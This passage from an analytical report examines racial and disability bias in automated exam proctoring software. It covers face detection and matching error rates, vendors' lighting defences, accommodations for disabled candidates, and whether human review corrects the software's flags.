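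These figures are average numbers of flags, so they do not mean that the software flagged five times as many darker-skinned students. One recording in the study had 57 flags, which would add 1.4 to the average for a group of 41. However, the researchers' statistical tests compared ranks, so a few extreme recordings could not have produced the significant differences by themselves.

Darker-skinned women had the worst results. They received 4.36 times as many flags as women with medium skin and 5.6 times as many as lighter-skinned women. Yoder-Himes and colleagues conclude that these women faced much more bias than darker-skinned men, but the evidence for that comparison is weaker. The study included only 17 darker-skinned men, and the software detected their faces 81 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for darker-skinned women. The men's average results also differed from those of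 lighter-skinned men, but most of these differences were not statistically significant in so small a group. Darker-skinned women also received more flags for internet interruptions than any other group, which may explain some of their extra flags.

### Rival explanations for the Louisville results

A difference in flags could reflect differences in the students' behaviour, equipment or rooms. To check this, the researchers watched the recordings that were still available, which covered 298 students, about 83 percent of the total.

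They looked first for signs of cheating, such as a second screen or a conversation about the exam, and found no significant difference by skin tone, race or sex. They saw possible cheating in only 12 recordings, none of them of Black students. Visible cheating is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap. Hidden cheating is harder to rule out, since the reviewers at Twente caught only one of six known cheats from similar recordings.

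Those 12 recordings also provide a small test of the software. Eight had a low review priority, two medium and two high, so an instructor who opened only the medium and high recordings would have missed two-thirds of them. A third of the 12 had a medium or high priority, compared with 18 percent of all students. Effective software should produce a difference in this direction, but with so few recordings it could easily be chance, and nobody established that these students had cheated.

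As far as the researchers could tell, movement did not explain the gap either. Students of every skin tone leaned on their hands, moved too close to the screen or left the picture. But the researchers recorded only whether a student ever moved in these ways, not how often. A student who slouched once counted the same as one who slouched throughout the exam, even though the two could have received very different numbers of flags.

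Connection problems were slightly more common among darker-skinned students. The software gave them significantly more flags for internet interruptions, but not for a reduced video frame rate. Neither flag differed significantly by race. Both flags were rare, so they could explain little of the gap. But students with very poor connections often had no recording, which kept them out of the data. The type of computer did not differ significantly between groups.

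Lighting is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. Students with darker and medium skin were more likely to have light coming from behind or from the side, while lighter-skinned students were more likely to have it in front (p = 0.03). Yoder-Himes and colleagues doubted that this could account for the much larger difference in flags, partly because the result was only weakly significant. But a p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if only chance were at work, not how much backlighting affects face detection. The researchers also recorded the light's direction but not its strength.

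The comparison by race gave the researchers a better argument that lighting did not explain the unequal errors. The software detected Black students' faces less often than White students' faces, although the direction of the light did not differ significantly between these groups. Across all students, the light's direction was not associated with flags, but the researchers acknowledged that it might still matter for darker-skinned students. Comparing only students lit from the front would have tested this more directly, but the 41 darker-skinned students were already a small group to divide.

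The study gives good evidence that Respondus Monitor treated these groups unequally in autumn 2020, and fairly good evidence that face detection was responsible. It covers one version of one product at one university, and it cannot show how many darker-skinned students were penalized. University records listed only three cases in which instructors had used the software's output, each time to support an allegation that had begun elsewhere. Instructors told the researchers that some colleagues relied on it more heavily and rarely reported those cases, so the official count may be too low.

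### What unequal error rates do to the meaning of a flag

When the false positive rate differs between groups, a flag is weaker evidence against some people than against others. Suppose two groups of 1,000 candidates each take the invented exam from the previous section, with the same base rate and sensitivity. The false positive rate is still 10 percent in one group but 30 percent in the other.

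| Invented exam | Group with 10% false positive rate | Group with 30% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating candidates flagged | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Honest candidates flagged | 98 of 980 | 294 of 980 |
| Predictive value | 11% | 4% |

A reviewer who knows only that the software flagged a candidate should be less suspicious if the candidate is from the second group. But an instructor who keeps seeing flags on that group may instead start to associate it with cheating. Yoder-Himes and colleagues raise this possible harm but did not measure it.

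Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose a more formal remedy, an upper limit on each group's false alarm rate. In the invented exam, a 10 percent limit would force the software to require stronger evidence before flagging candidates in the second group. It would then probably catch fewer of that group's cheats, unless someone improved the underlying measurement. Applying the limit also requires an estimate of each group's false alarm rate, and the previous section showed that such estimates are rare even for all candidates together. Fauss and Choi illustrated their method with synthetic data.

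### One face recognition model, three photo sets

Matching failures need separate tests. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered Examplify, the ExamSoft program that 99 of the 180 leading US law schools used. They found that it relied on face-api.js, a freely available face recognition model. Examplify compared the candidate's face with an existing photograph before the exam and, if the institution chose, repeated the check at intervals during the exam. Failing the first check could keep a candidate out of the exam, and failing a later one could send the recording to a human reviewer.

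The researchers ran the model on large collections of photographs, comparing each person's earliest picture with up to 50 later ones. The next table gives the false non-match rate by race for three collections. Its last column gives the false match rate, which is how often the model accepts a picture of someone else.

| Photo set | Black | White | Asian | Indian | Hispanic | False match rate, all subjects |
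|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | no figure | 0.1% | 21% |
| LFWA+ (photographs from everyday settings) | 23% | 22% | 18% | 21% | no figure | 0.69% |
| VGGFace2 (photographs from image searches) | 20% | 13% | 14% | 11% | no figure | 0.42% |

On VGGFace2, Examplify's model failed to match Black subjects about one and a half times as often as White subjects. On MORPH-II, it failed about half as often for Black subjects as for White subjects. Burgess and colleagues tested four other models, and two of them also did worse on Black subjects with VGGFace2 and worse on White subjects with MORPH-II.

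The model worked better for Black people than for White people on MORPH-II and worse on VGGFace2, so a company and a critic who each used only one collection could truthfully report opposite results. A claim that a face recognition product is biased or fair therefore means little unless readers know which photographs were used to test it. Images from an exam taken at home probably fall somewhere between these collections, because the exam software compares a posed identity photograph with webcam images taken in whatever light the room has.

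Results also vary much more between collections than between races. Among 1,000 Black candidates, about six would fail at the MORPH-II rate and about 200 at the VGGFace2 rate. But on MORPH-II the model also accepted the wrong person in 21 percent of comparisons. A model can reduce its false non-matches by accepting weaker matches, so anyone judging its fairness needs to see both error rates.

Burgess and colleagues interpret their results as showing that minority groups can be at a disadvantage depending on how someone takes the pictures. That interpretation fits the evidence better than one overall judgment of the model would. Their results are for race labels, an imprecise substitute for skin tone, and they did not count flags or accusations in real exams.

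More recent work on face recognition also finds that differences between groups depend on the images used. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found negligible differences on passport photographs but large ones on stills and video from security cameras, where Afro-Caribbean, Indonesian, and South and Southeast Asian faces had two to three times the average false match rate. In proctoring, a false match would let an impostor through rather than lock out the right candidate, so this result does not directly update Burgess and colleagues' figures.

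The same work shows that missed faces can distort a test of face matching. One system found no face in 22 percent of the images at its default setting, but in only 3.3 percent after the researchers lowered its minimum face size. Dropping the images in which the software found no face removes many of the most difficult ones, so the matching looks more accurate, and perhaps more equal, than it is.

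### The face detection code linked to Proctorio

Proctorio's relevant failure is in detecting faces, not matching them. Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, investigated it after the company claimed to have heard of fewer than five cases of race-related problems. Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* described the results in April 2021. Satheesan found that file names in Proctorio's browser extension matched those of OpenCV, a free image-processing library, and showed that the two gave identical results on the same set of faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted reproduced the analysis.

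Satheesan then ran the OpenCV models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection designed to represent several racial groups. The models failed to detect a face in 57 percent of the images with Black faces, 41 percent of those with Middle Eastern faces and 40 percent of those with white faces. Rates for the other groups were between 33 and 37 percent.

Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons, composite pictures and people hiding their faces, and that none of the images came from a webcam. This is a good reason not to treat 57 percent as the failure rate in an exam. Software that missed 40 percent of white faces during real exams would be almost unusable, so the images must have been harder than ordinary webcam video. The objection is weaker against the 17-point gap between Black and white faces, because the unsuitable images could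 explain that gap only if they were more common, or more difficult, among those labelled as Black.

*FairDeFace* (2025), an independent comparison of several face detectors, reports that OpenCV consistently did worse on Black people and on men, and worst on Black men. OpenCV offers more than one detector, so the comparison may not have used the models that Satheesan found in Proctorio. The paper also reports that MTCNN, another free detector, found nearly all faces in every collection, so a large racial gap in detection is avoidable, at least on those photographs.

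This evidence does not show how many flags Proctorio's detector caused. That number depends on whether the company adapted the OpenCV models, which it did not tell Motherboard, and on how many missed images it takes to produce a flag. Proctorio says that outside auditors found "no measurable bias" and that it makes their reports available to current and prospective partners, but its reply to the FairFace test gives no figures from them.

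### Sign-in failures and a disabled feature in Wisconsin

Candidates have described delays when proctoring software failed to detect or match their faces, even when the failure never led to a flag. Areeb Khan, a law student in New York, tried to sign in to a practice bar exam on Examplify in 2020 and received the message "Due to poor lighting we are unable to identify your face." The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reported that he added lights and then tried the bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment, but neither helped. He was able to sign in only after days of contact with customer service.

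Examplify had to find Khan's face before comparing it with a photograph, and the message does not show whether detection or matching failed. Khan suspected that his dark skin was the reason. ExamSoft replied that its identification process was "non-biased". Biometric Update's *Report alleges bias in ExamSoft facial recognition feature, proposes improvements* describes a report by the law professor Gabe Teninbaum, who found that matching failures particularly affected students of colour. Khan's case alone cannot establish how common such failures were, but it shows that finding more light, as advised, did not always work.

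The University of Wisconsin-Madison used Honorlock, whose software had a feature that paused an exam when it could not find the candidate's face. AP's *UW-Madison disables proctoring software amid complaints* reports that the university turned the feature off on 11 March 2021, after three students said it had activated because the software failed to recognise their darker skin. Honorlock replied that the students had looked down or away from their webcams, and that skin tone had nothing to do with it.

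Both explanations could be partly right. If a detector can barely find a dark face in dim light, it may lose that face after a smaller turn of the head than it would for someone else. To separate the two causes, someone would have to compare how often exams paused for students with different skin tones who moved in similar ways. Neither Honorlock nor the university reported doing so. According to Government Technology's *Anti-Cheating Software Drawing Criticism at Universities*, Honorlock told the university that it had no data indicating a problem, but that doesn't mean it had compared the groups and found no problem.

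The university did not endorse the students' explanation. Its spokesperson said that it had acted "out of an abundance of caution" and because of other concerns. That October, The Daily Cardinal's *UW-Madison renews its contract with Honorlock for another year* (2021) reported that the university was keeping the software. But disabling the pause removed a harm that human review could not have prevented, because a reviewer can dismiss a flag after the exam but cannot restore the time or concentration that a candidate lost while the exam was paused.

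### Whether lighting is an alternative to bias

Vendors often answer these complaints by pointing to lighting. Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, which addresses coverage of a discrimination complaint by the Amsterdam student Robin Pocornie, acknowledges that face detection depends on lighting but says this is true "for all users, no matter their skin color". It adds that glare from glasses and poor cameras can also cause failures.

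The physical part of this argument is sound. A camera needs enough light from the face to record its features, and darker skin reflects less light. In *Equity in Camera Technologies*, Borek (2024) photographed two mannequins with the same 50-dollar webcam under the same lighting, and the darker face came out underexposed. A 300-dollar webcam, which adjusted its exposure after detecting a face, showed the darker face much better but overexposed the rest of the scene. Borek then tested six devices with ten skin tones. For darker tones, the errors tended to be larger and varied more, both between devices and within the same device.

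A bright background makes a dark face even harder to detect, because the camera darkens the whole picture to compensate. Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew, in *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology*, explain that most video equipment then has trouble keeping enough contrast on the face, and that cheap webcams and slow connections add to the problem. They therefore advised instructors at the University of Denver to turn off Respondus Monitor's face detection.

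Lighting can also cause errors when software matches two pictures of a face. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) summarises experiments in which false non-matches increased when one picture of a person was much brighter than the other, or when both were too dark or too bright. A well-lit identity photograph, for example, is much brighter than a dim webcam image.

A detector can be biased even if poor lighting explains its failures, because it may need more light to detect darker skin. Suppose a detector works only if a face reflects at least 20 units of light towards the camera. If one candidate's skin reflects 50 percent of the light in the room and another's reflects 20 percent, the first candidate needs 40 units of light in the room and the second needs 100. These numbers are invented, and real cameras also adjust their exposure, which complicates the calculation.

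| Light in the room | Candidate with lighter skin | Candidate with darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units | not detected | not detected |
| 70 units | detected | not detected |
| 120 units | detected | detected |

Proctorio's statement is true of both candidates, because the detector fails to detect either of them if the room is dark enough. But in a room with 70 units of light, it fails to detect only the darker-skinned candidate, so lighting and skin tone cause the failure together. Either a lamp or a detector that needed less light would fix the problem.

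It is reasonable to call a fault bias if it appears only for some skin tones in light that is adequate for everyone else. Honest candidates who behave the same way in the same room then face different error rates for a reason unrelated to cheating. The fault can be bias even if nobody intended it and the software does not classify anyone by race.

The vendors' argument is stronger when the candidates' rooms differ. If darker-skinned candidates more often sit with a window behind them, as the Louisville recordings suggest, some of the gap would remain even with a detector that treated every face equally in the same light. A vendor could fairly attribute that part to the rooms. To separate the effects of the rooms and the software, researchers would need to film people with different skin tones in the same positions, under the same lights and with the same webcam, then run the proctoring software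 on the recordings. Borek's experiment did this for cameras but did not include proctoring software.

Vendors also decide how much light their software needs, within the limits of the camera. Baylor University's *Enhanced Flagging for Respondus Monitor*, a release note from about 2024, states that the product had improved enough to detect faces in very dark rooms. If so, at least some of the earlier failures came from the detector rather than the physics of skin and light. The note gives another reason to ask for better lighting: instructors want to see the candidate's face in the video. That purpose is legitimate, but candidates of every skin tone should be able to meet the lighting requirement with ordinary lamps.

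AI Incident Database's *Incident 158* describes Amaya Ross, a Black student who reportedly spent 45 minutes changing lights, shades and her position in February 2021 before proctoring software would accept her face for a 30-minute quiz. She finally succeeded by pointing an LED flashlight at her face. Her case supports the vendors' claim that more light can solve the problem, but it also shows that a candidate might need far more light than a normal room provides.

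Yoder-Himes and colleagues add that darker-skinned students who are advised to use extra lamps learn that the software treats them differently, which could cause stress and worsen their performance. Their study did not test that effect. The practical burden is easier to establish, because a candidate who must buy a lamp or arrive early to adjust it has to do something that others do not.

### Changes since 2022

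The Louisville figures are now six years old, and Respondus has changed its software considerably since then. FGCU's *Respondus Monitor Enhancements* (2023) says that Respondus now tests for effects of age, gender and skin tone every time it changes the code. Respondus' *The latest innovations in online proctoring* says that the company now trains its computer vision models entirely in-house, and lists 80 percent fewer false positive flags among the advantages.

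An improvement of that size would help many candidates, but it does not show whether the groups are now treated equally. If "missing from frame" flags fell by 80 percent for everyone, the Louisville averages would drop from 4.79 to 0.96 for darker-skinned students and from 0.83 to 0.17 for lighter-skinned ones. Darker-skinned students would still have nearly six times as many flags as their classmates. Most of the improvement might instead have come from fewer errors on dark faces, since the company's narrow definition of a false positive covers the kind of error that the Louisville results suggest. Only separate figures for each group could show which happened.

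Respondus' *Algorithm Fairness* cites a company white paper that uses Casual Conversations, a collection of videos that Meta (2021) released for testing software. The videos show 3,011 paid participants and are labeled for apparent skin tone and low lighting. They resemble webcam recordings much more closely than FairFace does, and the labels make it possible to compare skin tones in dim light. But the participants are talking to a camera, while exam candidates spend hours reading, writing and slouching. A detector that finds everybody's face equally well in these videos could still lose some faces more often than others during an exam.

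Respondus Monitor now also warns candidates, before and during the exam, when poor lighting keeps their faces from showing clearly, so that they can correct it. That should prevent some "missing from frame" flags. However, Respondus lists the warning as a flagged event, along with repeated lighting alerts and the candidate's decision to turn the alerts off. If cameras underexpose darker faces more often, some of the old inequality could return as lighting-related flags.

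At the University of Alabama, Respondus went further and disabled face detection. In an undated notice to staff, *Important Respondus Monitor Announcement*, Thompson attributes this to unspecified "concerns" with the feature. Candidates still check their camera position before starting, but can then proceed into the exam. This avoids detection failures, but the software no longer automatically detects when someone's face is out of view.

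Newer tests of other products suggest that the underlying problem persists. *SynPAIN* (2025) used computer-generated faces to test FaceReader, a commercial program that analyses facial expressions. The program failed to detect 11.4 percent of Black faces, compared with 1.0 percent of White and 0.8 percent of East Asian ones. Some of the faces showed pain, which made detection harder, and FaceReader is not proctoring software. The result shows that a commercial product could still have a large gap in 2025, but not whether Respondus or Proctorio had one.

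No published study since the Louisville study appears to have compared flags by skin tone on a current proctoring product. The closest recent work, *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025), found that human proctors were less likely to identify rule violations by candidates of similar nationality to their own than by other candidates. Gender and age had no such effect. Decisions that drew on AI signals seemed less prone to this favouritism than those based on human evaluation alone, though the researchers call for more evidence. They did not examine skin tone, so their result does not show whether the software's signals reduce or increase inequality between skin tones.

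## Disability and behaviour the software treats as abnormal

Many disabled candidates risk being flagged for behaviour caused by their disability. Proctoring software may correctly record that they looked away, spoke, moved or left the room, but wrongly treat this as a sign of cheating. This differs from failing to detect a dark-skinned candidate's face, where the measurement itself is wrong.

The two errors need different remedies. A better detector or a brighter lamp can fix a missed face, but a better gaze tracker would only record a candidate's involuntary eye movements more reliably. If those movements are frequent enough, the software will flag the candidate in every exam, whether or not they cheat, so the flag is not evidence of cheating. To interpret it correctly, a reviewer needs to know that the candidate has a condition that causes the movements, and the recording does not include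 that information.

Some disabled candidates also face measurement errors. Western Connecticut State University tells instructors in *Remote Proctoring Applications* that Proctorio may flag students with visual impairments because it cannot track where their eyes are focused. In *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies*, Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022) suggest that face recognition may also work less well for people with conditions that affect the bones of the face. They note that the US government's main tests of face recognition do not measure errors by disability.

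### How a disability can produce a flag

The table gives common examples of ordinary behaviour that resembles cheating.

| What the candidate does | What the software may record | What it could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Has involuntary eye movements | Gaze leaving the screen | Reading hidden notes |
| Has a tic, or fidgets to concentrate | Repeated head or body movement | Looking at something off camera |
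| Reads the questions aloud | Speech | Passing questions to someone else |
| Uses a screen magnifier and leans in to see | Keyboard shortcuts, a face partly out of view | Opening another program |
| Goes to the toilet or takes medication | No visible face | Consulting notes elsewhere |

More accurate detection can make some flags for disability-related behaviour more likely. Speech detection that ignores background noise helps candidates with noisy homes, but it can still flag a candidate who reads aloud because of a disability, since that candidate is speaking.

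Assistive software can cause problems even when the candidate sits still. According to Ohio State's *Accessibility in Honorlock*, Honorlock blocks certain key combinations, and trying one blurs the screen and produces a flag. The blocked combinations may include some shortcuts that assistive programs use. Magnification beyond 200 percent also works poorly.

An accommodation is a change to exam conditions that an institution approves because of a disability. Extra time, a common accommodation, can add flags even if the candidate does nothing unusual. A candidate who sets off two flags an hour will have four after a two-hour exam, but six after the three hours allowed by time and a half. Proctorio also compares completion times, and unless it allows for approved extra time, using that time could count as an abnormality.

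The idea that honest candidates sit still is older than proctoring software. *How to Keep Cheaters from Passing the Bar Exam*, published in The Bar Examiner, advises human proctors to watch for people who look into the distance, fidget with their clothing or sit awkwardly. A proctor in an exam hall could therefore also mistake the effects of a disability for signs of cheating, but software applies the assumption to every minute of every recording, often without any other information about the candidate. The librarian Shea Swauger, quoted in Healthy Debate (2021), argues that the default settings treat any departure from an "able-bodied, neurotypical ideal" as a threat to academic integrity.

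### What disabled candidates have reported

The evidence on disability consists of testimony, interviews and university guidance. It shows that the software flags disabled candidates for these reasons and describes how they respond, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Kwapisz and colleagues provide the most detailed accounts. They interviewed 16 students at US colleges who had official exam accommodations and had taken a proctored online exam in the previous two years. They recruited five people at their own institution, the University of Washington, through academic advisers, flyers and social media. To get a wider range of experiences, they added 13 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two of these 18 recruits were ineligible. Fifteen of the 16 students interviewed reported a mental health or psychological disability, such as anxiety, and many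 had other disabilities too.

Several students described trying not to move. One with ADHD tried to look straight ahead and avoid stimming (making repetitive movements or sounds), but anxiety made the movements harder to control. Another had been flagged before for stimming and for moving out of the camera's view, and worried that involuntary movements would hurt his result. A student who bites her nails put a sign on the wall reminding herself to keep her hands out of her mouth. Seven of the 16 students said that anxiety about the monitoring, or the effort of controlling their behaviour, made it harder to focus.

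A student who manages to sit still may get a clean report but a worse mark, and nobody reviewing flags would notice this harm. Anxiety can also make a flag more likely, because proctoring software checks for behaviours such as restless eyes and shifting in a seat. The Twente volunteers who acted nervous were only pretending, so they are a poor test of this.

One student's exam ended partway through because she had reached the maximum number of flags. She told the researchers that the flags came from clicking her screen magnifier and leaning towards the screen to see better. She explained this to the live proctor, who replied that flagging her was the procedure. She was allowed to retake the exam, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often.

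The researchers had only her account of these events. The software was also not solely responsible, since a person heard the explanation and still applied the rule. Her experience still shows how a limit on flags can lead to a student being penalised for a series of harmless actions before anyone asks whether she cheated. It also suggests that the outcome depended partly on who was watching.

These interviews cannot be used to estimate how often students are wrongly flagged. Students with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part, and the interview guide included a question about what they did to avoid being accused of cheating, which assumes they did something. The study also covered several kinds of proctoring, including live proctors and lockdown browsers, so not every complaint is about automated flags.

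In Courtney Bergan's case, a human proctor caused the harm. Bergan, who has low vision and post-traumatic stress disorder, took the LSAT, the US law school admission test, through ProctorU. According to the account that Brown and colleagues published, the proctor refused to allow the toilet and medication breaks in Bergan's approved accommodations. By the last section, Bergan was "just clicking through answers" to finish. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled movements, and feared that software would flag these movements in later exams, including the bar exam.

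Truthout's *Surveillance Tech Is Wrongly Accusing Disabled Students of Cheating on Tests* states that Proctorio would often accuse students at Miami University in Ohio of cheating if they had ADHD. *End Proctorio Use At Miami University*, a petition that the student Erik Johnson and anonymous contributors started in September 2020, makes a weaker claim. It argues that flagging students for looking away "negatively impacts people who have ADHD-like symptoms", but does not describe any student whom Proctorio flagged for this reason. The argument is plausible given how gaze detection works, but the petition is not evidence of repeated false accusations.

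Law graduates raised similar concerns before the October 2020 bar exams. In July 2020, the National Disabled Law Students Association published a report drawing on the experiences of 281 students, 260 of whom had registered for remotely proctored bar exams (described in Washington Lawyer, 2021). The association objected to rules against fidgeting, touching one's face, looking away and leaving the camera's view. Because the report predates the October exams, it is evidence about the rules candidates faced rather than the flags they received.

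### Why nobody has compared flag rates by disability

No published study appears to have compared how often proctoring software flags disabled and non-disabled candidates. The Louisville researchers could classify skin tone from photographs, but photographs do not show an attention disorder or a bowel condition. Vendors' reports to instructors list behaviour and technical events, not diagnoses. Researchers could match these reports to a university's accommodation records, but those records omit students who never asked for help. Kwapisz and colleagues note that people with hidden conditions may not disclose them or think of themselves as disabled.

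Small numbers also make unequal error rates hard to detect. Suppose a condition affects one in 100 candidates and raises the false positive rate from 10 to 30 percent. A course with 500 students would have about five with the condition, and the software would have a 17 percent chance of flagging none of them (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Detecting the difference reliably would take about 30 people with the condition, or about 3,000 candidates.

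Analysing students with different disabilities as one group would give a larger sample but could hide how particular disabilities affect flagging. A student with dyslexia who needs extra time may behave much like everyone else on camera, while a student with a severe tic may not. The average flag rate for "disabled students" could then look reassuring even if the software flagged the student with the tic in every exam.

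The available recordings may also leave out the people most at risk. California's remote bar exam in October 2020 excluded candidates who could not stay in front of the webcam for a whole section or who used screen-reading software, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Test Takers with Disabilities Sue State Bar of California* (2020). The State Bar's count of flagged candidates is therefore little evidence of how the software would have treated them. If students suppress their movements or skip breaks to avoid being flagged, the measured gap in flag rates would also understate the burden on them.

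A large university could overcome some of these problems by linking several years of proctoring and accommodation records, with students' consent. Researchers could also film volunteers with a particular condition and a comparison group taking the same mock exam honestly. This would measure false positives directly, but the volunteers might behave differently under the pressure of a real exam.

### Accommodation as a remedy

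Institutions usually accommodate disabilities individually. An accommodation prevents a false accusation only if the candidate discloses the disability, staff set up the exam correctly, and the person reviewing the recording knows what the institution approved. If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three would work for about 73 percent of candidates.

Disclosure takes effort and can be uncomfortable. Jordan Berger, who took the New York bar exam, told Washington Lawyer that she had asked a doctor to observe her fidgeting because she did not know how else to prove she wasn't cheating. ProctorU's *Accessibility Accommodations and Process Exceptions* lists screen magnifiers and additional breaks among the accommodations that need advance notice. Even students with approved accommodations may hesitate to use them. One told Healthy Debate that she avoided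 using hers in full because she worried about being accused of cheating.

How a university accommodates a student depends on the product. Ohio State tells instructors that Honorlock does not let them exempt individual students from an exam's settings. If a setting conflicts with a student's accommodation, the university requires another method of proctoring, which may mean taking the exam without Honorlock.

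Ohio State's *Honorlock Exam Flexibility for Specific Students* says that for a student to take an exam without Honorlock's proctoring, a member of staff or another approved proctor must enter a code when the student starts. They must not give the code to the student, because anyone in the course could use it to avoid proctoring. If the proctor is supervising by video call, the guide recommends taking remote control of the student's computer to enter it. A student who only needed the software to ignore one behaviour may therefore have to arrange a separate proctor and let that person control their computer.

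Other universities are more flexible. Miami University tells staff they can turn Proctorio off for individual students or make a copy of the quiz with different settings. Penn State's *Extended Time and Proctored Exam Accommodations* also mentions setting up a separate exam for Honorlock. Remote proctoring therefore does not require Ohio State's restriction, and a separate exam can sometimes avoid it if someone creates it in time.

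Adjusting Proctorio's weights for one candidate could reduce false positives while leaving the other checks on. In the invented scoring example, setting the weight for head and eye movement to 0 would lower Candidate A's score from 23 to 9. But the score would then no longer reflect suspicious glances, so the institution would have to accept slightly less security or check for them another way.

The software may flag a behaviour even when it is permitted. Cuesta College's *Honorlock Faculty Resources* describes a "Restroom Breaks Allowed" setting, which lets candidates leave the camera's view for a short time, but Honorlock still flags the session of anyone who does so. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock*, a guide updated in December 2025, tells staff that a student who leaves the seat to stretch, use a medical device or go to the toilet may receive the flag "Face not clearly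 visible". This description does not distinguish an approved break from an unexplained absence.

The outcome then depends on whether the reviewer knows about the accommodation. WCSU tells instructors to ignore "false positives" caused by a visual impairment, and notes that eye movement, fidgeting and resting can be effects of a disability or ways of managing one. This advice works if the instructor knows the student and remembers it. But the flags may already have raised the student's suspicion score, and an instructor with many recordings must still work out which flags to ignore.

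Ohio State asks instructors to review the entire exam video and to assure students that flags for approved behaviour will not count against them. Watching the whole video gives the reviewer more context than watching only the flagged moments. But it takes longest for students with extra time, and it means they are watched more closely than classmates whose recordings nobody opens. The Wisconsin guide recommends recording each student's arrangements by email, which at least gives the student and the instructor something to refer to later.

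Caitlyn Tallarico, a Pennsylvania bar exam candidate with type 1 diabetes, expected to be flagged if her glucose monitor beeped or she needed food or juice. *Grads With Disabilities Left 'Forgotten' In Remote Bar Exams* (Wichert, 2020) reported that she had told the state's examiners about her condition. Their chair, David Fine, said that "the flag itself means nothing" and that a reviewer who saw such a candidate treating diabetes would dismiss it. Flags should be reviewed this way, and doing so addresses the fear of a wrongful penalty as long as the reviewer knows about the candidate's condition. It does not resolve Tallarico's other complaint, that worrying about flags would distract her during the exam.

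ExamSoft told Bloomberg Tax that its human reviewers did not know what the AI had concluded, and that this helped remove bias against disabled candidates and others. Hiding the result can stop reviewers from deferring to the software. But a reviewer who does not know about a candidate's eye condition may independently find the same movements suspicious. To avoid this kind of error, reviewers also need to know more about the candidate.

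Some accommodations fail before anyone reviews a recording. Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed one student who said the software had cut off her extra time and another who said it had not allowed the accommodations at all. A third could not reach the proctor when she needed to change a wet diaper, and finished the exam in it. One student, however, was able to opt out of video monitoring after telling the disability office that the feeling of being watched made it hard to concentrate.

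### Home exams can also remove barriers

Abolishing remote exams would hurt some of the people the software treats badly. One student interviewed by Kwapisz and colleagues had taken a quiz while in hospital, and said she would previously have had to miss work or drop out when she was ill. Others valued being able to work from home, and several accepted the monitoring in exchange. An exam hall can be a greater obstacle than a webcam for candidates who have difficulty travelling or whose symptoms are unpredictable.

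Proctorio makes a similar argument, citing observations by Rom Delacroix of the University of Tampa that students with ADHD scored higher and focused better in an environment of their choice. Proctorio has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Better scores could reflect a real benefit of working somewhere quiet and familiar, but they would not show that the software flagged these students fairly.

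That benefit comes from the location, and institutions can offer it without automated flags. Beth Karp, a law graduate whose disability makes her sensitive to light, could not take the Illinois remote bar exam. Wichert reports that after a disability rights group wrote on her behalf, the state let her take a paper exam alone in a hotel room, with a proctor on Zoom. She needed legal help to get this arrangement, and it would be expensive to provide for thousands of candidates.

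California's examiners considered similar arrangements impractical. They told a federal court that they had to keep physical custody of paper exams, because a leak could invalidate the test for some 10,000 people. The judge refused to order home accommodations for three disabled candidates, finding that the proposed alternatives would place an undue burden on the State Bar. The candidates therefore had to either go without certain accommodations or travel to an exam site during the pandemic.

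The same conflict has returned as testing bodies move exams back to centres. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, has required almost everyone to test in person since August 2026, but its *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* still allows remote testing for certain disability-related accommodations. Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, explains that the exception covers medically justified needs that a test centre cannot meet, and that a human proctor watches in real time. These test takers can still take the exam at home, but a live proctor can also fail to honour an accommodation, as Bergan found.

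It is less clear whether ACCA, a global accountancy body that has withdrawn most of its remote exams, makes a similar exception. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the London law firm Kingsley Napley, says that remote exams remain available for medical needs. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* lists an exception only for countries without exam centres. ACCA's answer to whether students with additional support needs can test remotely is that it will support them "within our exam centres". Its list of possible adjustments includes an "alternative site arrangement" but does not mention taking the exam at home.

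## Whether human review corrects the software

The vendors' main defence is that the software only flags and a person decides. According to *Good proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020), some companies also claim that AI and trained human proctors together give the most accurate results.

Human review can correct the software only if someone reviews the recording before acting on a flag, and the recording shows enough to tell cheating from innocent behaviour. The reviewer must also judge independently of the software's score and be able to clear a candidate without any disadvantage to themselves.

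### Whether anyone reviews the recording

In May 2021, ProctorU (2021) announced that it would stop selling services in which software recorded and flagged exam sessions and left the institution to review them. The company gave three reasons: institutions did not review sessions consistently, the arrangement made it easier to implicate candidates unfairly, and it gave instructors too much work. ProctorU maintained that only the school or test provider had ever decided who was guilty of misconduct. But the product it withdrew used the same arrangement that vendors cite in their defence, in which software flags sessions and the institution decides.

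The 11 percent review rate quoted earlier from ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, appeared in Times Higher Education as a share of all the sessions the company had recorded. The company's own statement applies the figure only to sessions its software had tagged as suspicious. Institutions that review 11 percent of all recordings might be checking every flagged one, but if they review only 11 percent of flagged recordings, they leave most flags unchecked. The company's statement is probably more reliable, since it refers specifically to tagged sessions.

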